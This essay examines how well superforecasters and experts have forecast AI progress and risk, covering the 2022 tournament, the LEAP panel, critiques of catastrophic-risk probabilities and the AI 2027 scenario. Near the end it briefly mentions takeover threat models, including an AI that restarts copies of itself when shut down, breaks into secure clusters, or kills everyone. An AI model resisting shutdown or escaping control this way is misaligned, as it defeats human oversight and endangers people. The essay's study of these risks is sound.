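By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did. Three of the AI questions asked how well the best system would score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. The benchmarks were MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave in 2022 to the actual outcomes.

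| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected less progress than there was, and the superforecasters did clearly worse. One surprise at 10% would be weak evidence of poor forecasting. Four out of four is stronger evidence, but not as strong as it would be if the outcomes were independent. In that case, the superforecasters' forecasts would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' at about 1 in 500. But anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to be wrong on all four, so the table is better read as showing one large mistake about the speed of AI than four separate ones.

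The participants were too optimistic about climate technology, which suggests that they were not simply cautious about all new technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

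In all of these examples, the experts predicted more progress than the superforecasters. This made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, which may help explain why neither group came out ahead overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was not statistically significant, at 0.18 standard deviations, or roughly the difference between the 50th and the 57th percentile. The four results above may seem a reason to prefer the experts' forecasts on AI, but a similar preference would have backfired on climate technology.

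Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average performance would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But the typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or figures that move slowly. Predicting no change would have worked very badly for the AI benchmarks. Still, an official who wants a two-year forecast of a published statistic should extend the trend of the past few years before paying for a better forecast.

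The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts, which would lift someone from the 50th percentile to about the 84th if the scores followed a bell curve. There was weak evidence that this median beat the "no change" rule, but it did not beat the extrapolated trend.

The institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate in the short run had given higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so these results are no basis for choosing between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. However, the test could easily have missed a modest relationship, because there were only 38 questions and the participants were so similar in ability.

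The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will have affirmed this, and the experts gave 9%.

### A panel that answers every month

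A single tournament records what people thought in one year, and the 2022 forecasts were made before most of the public had used a chatbot. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month and is due to run for at least three years. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

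Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they sought the people a policymaker would be most inclined to consult. They listed much-cited researchers, people who wrote the top-rated papers at leading conferences, contributors to the most advanced models and staff of policy institutes. Fewer than one in ten of those listed took part. Giving more weight to members from under-represented groups did not change the main conclusions. However, if people who find AI exciting are more likely to join a panel about it, giving more weight to the economists who joined will not make up for the less interested economists who didn't.

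Each question comes with background information, past figures and rules for resolving it. Members usually give low, central and high estimates and write down their reasons. The institute ties part of their pay to accuracy under a proper scoring rule. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

An early question was what share of US working hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert's central estimate was 18%. The median low estimate was 9%, meaning a 75% chance that the true figure will be at least that high. The panel had seen 2% as the latest figure, from a working paper whose estimate was later revised to about 4%. The experts' low estimate was more than four times the figure they had seen, but only about twice the revised one. Some experts might have given higher estimates if they had known about the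 revision.

The experts disagreed widely around the median. The most optimistic quarter predicted that drugs discovered by AI would bring in at least half of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter predicted less than a tenth. Across all questions of this kind, about half of the total variation came from differences between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

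Experts' forecasts differed little by profession. The researchers compared the four professions in pairs across many questions, and 7.8% of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This goes against the common belief that economists are more sceptical about AI than people in the industry. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they differed they usually expected less progress.

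The panel's forecasts were much more cautious than the public statements of the heads of AI companies. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk expected AI to exceed the intelligence of any single human, probably by the end of 2025. The panel's forecasts can be checked, but it is hard to say who has been closer to the truth so far, because nobody defined in advance what would count as "broadly better" or as exceeding a person's intelligence.

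### A share of votes reported as a probability

The institute based its best-known comparison with these company leaders on a number it had described wrongly. One question in the first survey gave three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. The experts' average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. When Murphy and colleagues first released their paper in November 2025, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

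But the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose, in 2030, each scenario as the best match for reality. A share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose a panel member thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the share choosing it is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%, even though she puts the chance of rapid progress at 20%. Her forecast would change if she had a different opinion of her colleagues' judgement, even if her view of AI stayed the same.

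Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the mistake. It probably affected the answers as well as the report, because at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question in the same way. No one can tell how many others did, so rewording the result cannot fully correct it. The critics also complained that even the slow scenario described a lot of progress, and that panel members could not choose anything slower. One of the researchers replied that some members thought the slow scenario had already happened.

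Within a few weeks, the institute corrected both its paper and its post introducing the panel. Both now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The institute had also agreed to make clear that panelists choose the closest of three scenarios, so a vote for one does not mean that every detail in it has come true.

The researchers asked such a roundabout question because they wanted to score the answers and pay people for accuracy. In 2030 there may be no agreed fact about whether progress was "rapid", but a vote by the panel would give them a result to score against. They could have asked for the probability that most of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, which can also be scored. A separate question about what each person believed would have been useful too, even though nobody could score it. The error concerned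 one question out of 18 and doesn't undermine the others, but journalists were most likely to quote that one.

In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objected that the institute's blog post about a later survey, on when AI would outperform superforecasters, left out the nuance of the full report. The firm has a commercial interest in the answer to that question. Either way, readers should check the exact question before quoting one of the panel's numbers.

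### What moved in nine months

The eighth survey, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the first. It used a scale devised by the American statistician and election forecaster Nate Silver to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Members gave a probability for each level that AI might have reached by 2040. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), shows the average expected level among people who answered both times.

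| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters' average answer rose twice as much as the experts', closing about half of the gap between the two groups. Of the experts and superforecasters combined, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one level. The averages rose because slightly more people made these larger changes upward than downward.

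The same survey included a question about AGI, strictly defined as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. This forecast also depends on a future vote, but the experts were asked for the probability of a majority, which avoids the earlier confusion.

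If AGI does arrive, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. With an 80% chance that it arrives at all, and an even chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. The date by which the experts think AGI is more likely than not to have arrived is therefore later, between 2050 and 2065, and a headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be wrong.

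Metaculus users have given much earlier dates, with medians for general AI in the early 2030s. Some of the difference from the panel's 2050 is probably due to definitions, since Metaculus does not require a system to beat top professionals in every desk job at a reasonable price. People who choose to forecast AGI on a website may also be more enthusiastic about the subject than the panel's economists. Because the two groups were asked different questions, the gap between their dates does not measure how much they disagree.

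### Forecasts that AI has already overtaken

Results are already in for some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

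The experts' forecast was wrong, but the test was very small. A reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post that the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. A forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems. The experts thought it would take five years to get to five problems, and it took weeks, but a jump from one problem to five is less dramatic than "five years early" suggests.

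A second case is the length of the tasks that AI can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a human expert would need for the longest software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. When the eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours at 80% success. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which exceeded the public's year-end forecast and came close to the other two.

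The institute also asked when a model would complete eight-hour tasks at the same success rate. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings above the result for Mythos, which had doubled the previous record in a single update. Progress would have to slow considerably for the experts' date to be right. On this question the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did, whereas in 2022 they had expected slower progress.

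Like the results of the 2022 tournament, both results suggest that forecasters underestimate AI progress, even though the panel had three more years of rapid progress to learn from. Early misses are bound to be underestimates, though, because a forecast for 2030 that was too low can be exceeded in 2026, while one that was too high can't be proved wrong until 2030. The panel's forecasts about work, electricity and medicine may yet prove too high. Benchmark scores can also rise much faster than companies and hospitals change how they work, so a forecaster who was wrong about benchmarks could still be right about those changes.

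### What the panel expects of the dangers

In May and June 2026 the panel forecast the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, using the tournament's threshold of a tenth of humanity. The table gives the median expert's forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which depend on how fast AI progresses by 2030.

| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
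|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a fivefold increase in risk, which fits the last two rows, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. In the rapid case, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt effective safeguards before a catastrophe killed a tenth of the world's population.

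Some of the other questions will be settled sooner. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order did not count under the question's rules because the models had already been released, though many people would call it a restriction.

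The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave it an even chance of happening by 2035 if it happens at all, which implies an overall chance of roughly one in three by then.

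## Can a good record vouch for an estimate of catastrophic risk?

A superforecaster who puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% has built her record mostly on political questions that closed within a year. Trusting her estimate because of that record means assuming that skill at those questions carries over to forecasting extinction. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can check this assumption, and that governments should therefore not base policy on such estimates.

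### What could support the number

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence. For most risks, the evidence is how often similar things have happened. A car insurer looks at past accidents among drivers in the same city. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, but it would still be accurate enough to price a policy. In politics it is harder to choose which past events count as similar. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion, but all of these have happened before. People have compared extinction by AI to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these helps much with the main uncertainties,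 which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

A tested theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid impact has been observed to destroy a civilisation, but scientists can estimate how often large impacts occur by extrapolating from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain's, but this assumption is much shakier than those behind the asteroid estimates, and it doesn't address loss of control.

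That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and an outsider's only reason to trust it is her record. Narayanan and Kapoor think her record can't justify that trust either. If someone who had predicted many elections correctly announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe her because of her election record. Extinction is also too rare and too distant for anyone to build a record of forecasting it. The estimates differ widely too, with the middle half of the AI experts' answers in the 2022 tournament ranging from 0.25% to 12%.

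### How many forecasts would it take?

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by AI at 1%, another puts it at one in a million, and the first has the better record. She may have earned that record on everyday questions while overestimating every rare danger thousands of times over. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that no scoring rule penalises such overestimates enough for anyone to notice.

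In the essay's example, two forecasters, F and G, answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and both forecasters know them. F always states the true probability. G does the same, except that he never gives a probability below 1%. F is the better forecaster, but the essay estimates that each would have to answer around a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before there was a 95% chance that F's score was better.

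The reasoning is in a footnote. If ε is G's floor (here 0.01), F and G follow different rules on only a fraction ε of the questions. By the footnote's estimate, F's average advantage over all questions is roughly ε² for the logarithmic score and ε³ for the Brier score, and the variance, a measure of how much luck moves the scores, is about 0.1 for both scores. F's advantage can then be distinguished from luck after about 1/ε⁴ questions (a hundred million) with the logarithmic score, or 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) with the Brier score.

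These figures are orders of magnitude, and the footnote ignores constant factors. With the constants included, F's average advantage is about ε²/4, or 0.000025, under the logarithmic score and ε³/3, or 0.00000033, under the Brier score. The variance of a single score is 0.25 for the logarithmic rule and 0.039 for the Brier rule. If *d* is the advantage and *v* the variance, each forecaster must answer 2*v*(1.645/*d*)² questions to give F a 95% chance of leading. That is about 2.1 billion questions for the logarithmic score and 1.9 trillion for the Brier score, so on the essay's own assumptions, even more questions are needed than it estimates.

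However, the result depends heavily on the assumption that F and G answer different questions. In a fair contest, they would answer the same ones. Their forecasts and scores would then be identical on 99% of the questions, so luck on those questions would cancel out. The table shows how many questions each would have to answer.

| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G | 2.1 billion | 1.9 trillion |
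| The same for both | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| The same for both, all with true probabilities under 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The figure in the last row is probably somewhat too low, because the formula assumes a bell curve and only about five of the thousand or so events would happen. Even so, a large platform could run a test of roughly this size. A cruder check needs fewer questions. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, she has probably been overestimating, because if 1% were the true probability, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the difficulty when they call the systematic overestimation of rare events "simply empirically undetectable".

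The test gets harder as the probabilities get smaller. To detect a forecaster who never goes below 0.01%, the organisers would need about 108,000 questions with true probabilities below 0.01%, which is more than anyone will write. A test on coups and bank failures would also show only that G overestimates the probability of those events. Whether he makes the same mistake about AI again depends on how similar the events are. The corrected arithmetic therefore weakens the statistical objection but not the one about reference classes, so the argument has to rely mostly on the latter.

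Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up. They think an unsure person should choose the top of her range because the logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes so heavily. But they note in another footnote that the rule rewards the mean of the range, which undercuts this argument. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million gets the best expected score by answering about 1%. That is well above her lower figure, but it is the correct probability given her beliefs, so the rule hasn't made her exaggerate.

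### Forecasts made 25 years ago

It would help to know how quickly accuracy declines as forecasts look further ahead, but few old forecasts can be used to measure this. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many were too vague to judge, while for others the necessary data are secret, unreliable or missing. Some of the precise ones did well. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. But population changes slowly, and the forecast didn't include a probability, so we can't tell whether the forecasters were overconfident.

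In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people, and in 1997 another 34, for the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered questions about border changes. Once the 25 years were up, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024). The table gives the average Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale. The simple rule's forecast for every country is the actual frequency of such changes, which nobody could have known in advance.

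| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, simple rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, simple rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Everyone's penalties grew with time, partly because more happens in 25 years than in five. The comparison with the simple rule allows for this. At 25 years the nuclear specialists' penalty was still only half the rule's. On average they gave a 72% chance to the countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. On border questions, the forecasters' penalty was a third lower than the rule's at five years but only about an eighth lower at 25. Tetlock and colleagues project that border forecasts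 looking a little over 50 years ahead would be no better than answering 50% every time, though they are extrapolating from three points.

Claims that nobody can forecast 25 years ahead are too sweeping, but the evidence against them is slight. The nuclear result depends on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers' significance tests treated the same country at 5, 10 and 25 years as separate cases, which makes the specialists' lead look more certain than it is. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a chance. But participants spent only about a minute on each country and might have done better with more time.

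None of these people was a superforecaster, as the word didn't exist yet, so the study offers no direct evidence that a superforecaster's skill lasts for decades. It gives some evidence that knowledge of a technical subject does. If they had to trust either estimate, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters' over the AI experts', because they believe research shows experts to be worse forecasters. But the best long-range data available show experts doing better on nuclear weapons and no difference on borders.

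The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which is closer to the kind of catastrophe at issue. For the next 25 years, the specialists gave 11% and the others 18%. No one used a nuclear weapon in that period, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups gave nearly the same estimates for the next 100 years, 40% and 42%, so the better record does not help in choosing a long-run estimate.

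The ranking was fragile too. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if someone had used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have had the worse logarithmic penalty, 3.21 against 2.63. Because we have only one history to observe, we can't tell whether the danger was small or the world was lucky. If the true risk had been 5% a year, the world would still have had a 28% chance of getting through the 25 years unharmed.

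Anyone can check immediately whether a person's distant forecast is consistent with their nearer ones. A constant risk of 1% a year amounts to 63% over a century, because the chance of escaping every year is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Most people in the study raised their estimates too little as the period got longer, and the nuclear specialists came closest to the right arithmetic. This check catches careless forecasters, but someone who starts from the wrong annual risk can still pass it by compounding that risk correctly.

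### Scoring forecasters against each other

The 2022 tournament paid bonuses for guessing other participants' forecasts. This is an example of reciprocal scoring, the Forecasting Research Institute's main way to score forecasts without a long wait for the outcomes. If a forecaster can't find out what the others will say, and if careful work brings everyone nearer to the truth, her best strategy is to estimate the true probability and assume the others will do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method has worked where researchers could check it. In forecasts of the effects of COVID-19 policies, for example, it did as well as ordinary scoring.

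Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's answers may not work for AI risk. Effort brings people nearer to the truth only if there is evidence to find. Forecasters can also guess each other's answers more easily now that the tournament's medians are public. Someone in a repeat of the tournament could start from the published median of 0.38%, adjust it slightly for recent news and expect a good reward. The estimates might then move closer together without anyone having learned more about the risk.

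Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from correcting a shared mistake. Suppose everyone else will say 1%, and one person finds a flaw in the group's reasoning that lowers her own estimate to 0.1%. Unless she can persuade the others first, she will be rewarded for saying 1%, whereas ordinary scoring would eventually reward her for being right. Agreement produced this way is therefore weak evidence about the risk.

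### Signs that could appear by 2030

Another way to avoid waiting is to find events that should happen soon if the danger is real. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look for such events together. It called the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly investigate why they disagree. The participants who were concerned about AI were all experts in relevant fields, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

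The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. For each question, they estimated the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe with and without it. The table shows how this works for two invented participants who start from the groups' estimates.

| Participant | Chance of a warning sign by 2030 | Chance of catastrophe if it appears | Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | Overall |
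|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 40% | 26% | 16% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 0.66% | 0.06% | 0.12% |

Learning whether the warning sign appears would change both their estimates, but it wouldn't necessarily bring them closer together. The gap between them would grow from about 20 percentage points to 25 if the sign appeared and fall to 16 if it didn't. Each expects the evidence to move the other's estimate towards her own. The sceptic thinks the sign is unlikely, so she expects the concerned participant's estimate to fall to 17% on average, while the concerned participant expects the sceptic's to rise to 0.3%.

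The real participants found nothing that would settle their disagreement. Neither group moved much towards the other, and the answer to one of their best questions would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. If the participants judged their own future reactions correctly, this limits how much anyone can learn about the long-run risk from events before 2030. The study also had only 22 participants, and a different 22 would probably have produced different medians.

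The groups were much closer on the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm over the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called this one of the project's most thought-provoking results. It suggests that part of the dispute is about speed. But severe harm included very low well-being and large falls in population as well as extinction, so the groups may still have disagreed about the long-run risk of extinction.

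The two sides also reasoned differently. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the concerned participants gave weight to the fact that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones extinct. The sceptics replied that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. A record of accurate forecasts about elections, or even about AI benchmarks, can't easily show which attitude is right.

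Near-term signs also have to be well defined. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report couldn't tell whether one of its criteria meant an AI that restarts copies of itself when one is shut down or an AI that breaks into secure computing clusters, which would be much harder. Narayanan and Kapoor, who support forecasting AI milestones, have a related complaint about a Metaculus question. In 2024, users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The two agreed with the figure, but only because the question was about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought passing those exams would reveal little about whether AI could replace workers, let alone about extinction.

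Conditional forecasts can at least expose contradictions in a forecaster's estimates. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of human extinction by AI at one in a million. She also sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that cuts off the US power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise her extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of an attack multiplied by a one in a thousand chance of extinction after it is one in 100,000, ten times her overall estimate. She has to change at least one of her answers, even though no one knows the true risk.

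Defenders of risk forecasting add that short-term questions make people accountable. They argue that if someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, we have reason to doubt him when he dismisses its dangers. This seems fair when his argument depends on slow progress. But it does not yet help anyone choose a risk estimate, because short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were not correlated in the 2022 tournament.

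### Who owes whom a reason

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This argument would hold even if a forecaster's skill could be measured perfectly. If a government banned companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, the companies and the people who use such models would bear most of the burden. They could fairly ask for a better justification than the forecasters' excellent Brier scores.

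This is a good objection to expensive or coercive policies that rest only on a number. It has less force against cheap measures, such as paying for safety research or requiring companies to report accidents. It also leaves out the people who would suffer if the danger were real and the government did nothing, and who could ask for a justification too. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and they treat possible underestimates of the risk as outside their essay's scope. That is a defensible view of when governments may interfere, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

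Uncertainty can make a very low estimate harder to defend. Suppose someone estimates a risk at one in a million but admits a 1% chance that her reasoning is badly wrong, in which case the risk would be 1%. Her overall estimate should then be about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than her original figure. The essay quotes Nick Bostrom's point that doubts of this kind often dominate when a probability is low and the consequences are severe. It rightly concludes that such estimates must be guesses, and this applies to reassuring estimates too.

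Lohn illustrates the difference between ignorance and low risk with a die. An observer has seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. She can be sure of only one star, so the evidence supports a confidence of 1/6 in rolling a star. But the three hidden sides might have stars too, so the plausibility of rolling a star, meaning the highest probability the evidence allows, is 4/6. If she assumes the hidden sides are like the visible ones, she will put the probability at 1/3.

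A single probability doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it is. An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might have strong evidence on both sides, or she might have almost none and think the little she has points three to one against. In the second case the evidence rules out almost nothing, and Lohn puts the plausibility of catastrophe at 99.7%. He advises officials to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

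Those are sensible questions, but turning the answers into numbers brings back many of the old problems. Lohn concedes that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable, and with less practice than they have at probabilities. The result also depends on how an analyst combines the experts' answers. If one expert is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another is 20% confident, and each assigns the rest of their confidence to there not being one, one standard method gives a combined plausibility of 4% and another gives 32%.

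A number can still make a disagreement clearer, since "negligible" may mean one in a hundred to one person and one in a million to another. Narayanan and Kapoor use that word when they recommend policies that would do good even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but they don't say by how much. A reader commented below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also asked whether the recommended policies should have to work if the risk is high.

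## How are forecasts used in the debate on AI risk?

People quote estimates of catastrophic risk whether or not anyone can validate them. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. A writer can reassure or alarm readers by choosing which figure to report, and quote the tournament correctly either way.

Even the lower figure would justify paying for a cheap programme to reduce the risk. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk by a tenth would save about 3 million lives on average by the superforecasters' estimate, and 24 million by the experts'. The choice between the two estimates matters for measures that would require large sacrifices, such as stopping a line of research altogether.

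*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of scientific progress against its dangers, took the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe. It did so because many of the participants had a forecasting record, and because they had heard from specialists and could earn money for doing well. These are sensible reasons to prefer the tournament's forecasts to other guesses, but they don't show how accurate the forecasts are. The paper also warned that the forecasts might be wrong and that the tournament's two groups disagreed substantially.

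### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit group, published AI 2027, the AI forecast that reached the highest office. It is a story, with dates, about how AI might develop over the next few years. In it, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at almost everything, follows by early 2028. The United States and China race each other and cut corners on safety. In one ending the AI kills everyone, and in the other a small group of officials and company heads holds most of the power.

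Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) opened with the group's credentials, starting with a 2021 blog post in which its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had predicted the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" but listed some exceptions. American limits on chip exports and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy both came in 2022, roughly two or more years earlier than Kokotajlo expected. The wave of AI propaganda he predicted had not come. OpenAI later hired him, and he left in 2024 after a public dispute.

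The 2021 post is impressive, but nobody scored it. Readers found that it strongly resembled later events, but they were reading it because it had turned out well. Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland, a member of Samotsvety, had a more conventional record. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting platform. However, no leaderboard had yet measured how well anyone predicted when AI would take over AI research.

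Some of the forecasters who worked on AI 2027 disagreed with its dates. FutureSearch (2025), a company that co-wrote the supporting forecast of when AI would match the best programmers, expected this to take about three times as long as the AI Futures Project's forecasters did. A newspaper that described AI 2027 as the view of top forecasters would therefore have misrepresented some of those involved.

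### What a scenario claims

A scored forecast attaches a probability to a question with a definite answer. A scenario describes one course of events, and each added detail makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

The year in the title was also easy to misunderstand, because it was the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, while his median, the date with an even chance either side, was 2028. Alexander said the team kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gives a 10% chance that a milestone arrives in 2026, 20% for 2027, 15% for 2028 and 10% for 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median falls in 2029, and she sees a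 70% chance that the milestone won't arrive by the end of 2027. Alexander described the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast" one, which leaves about a one in five chance that things move at least that quickly.

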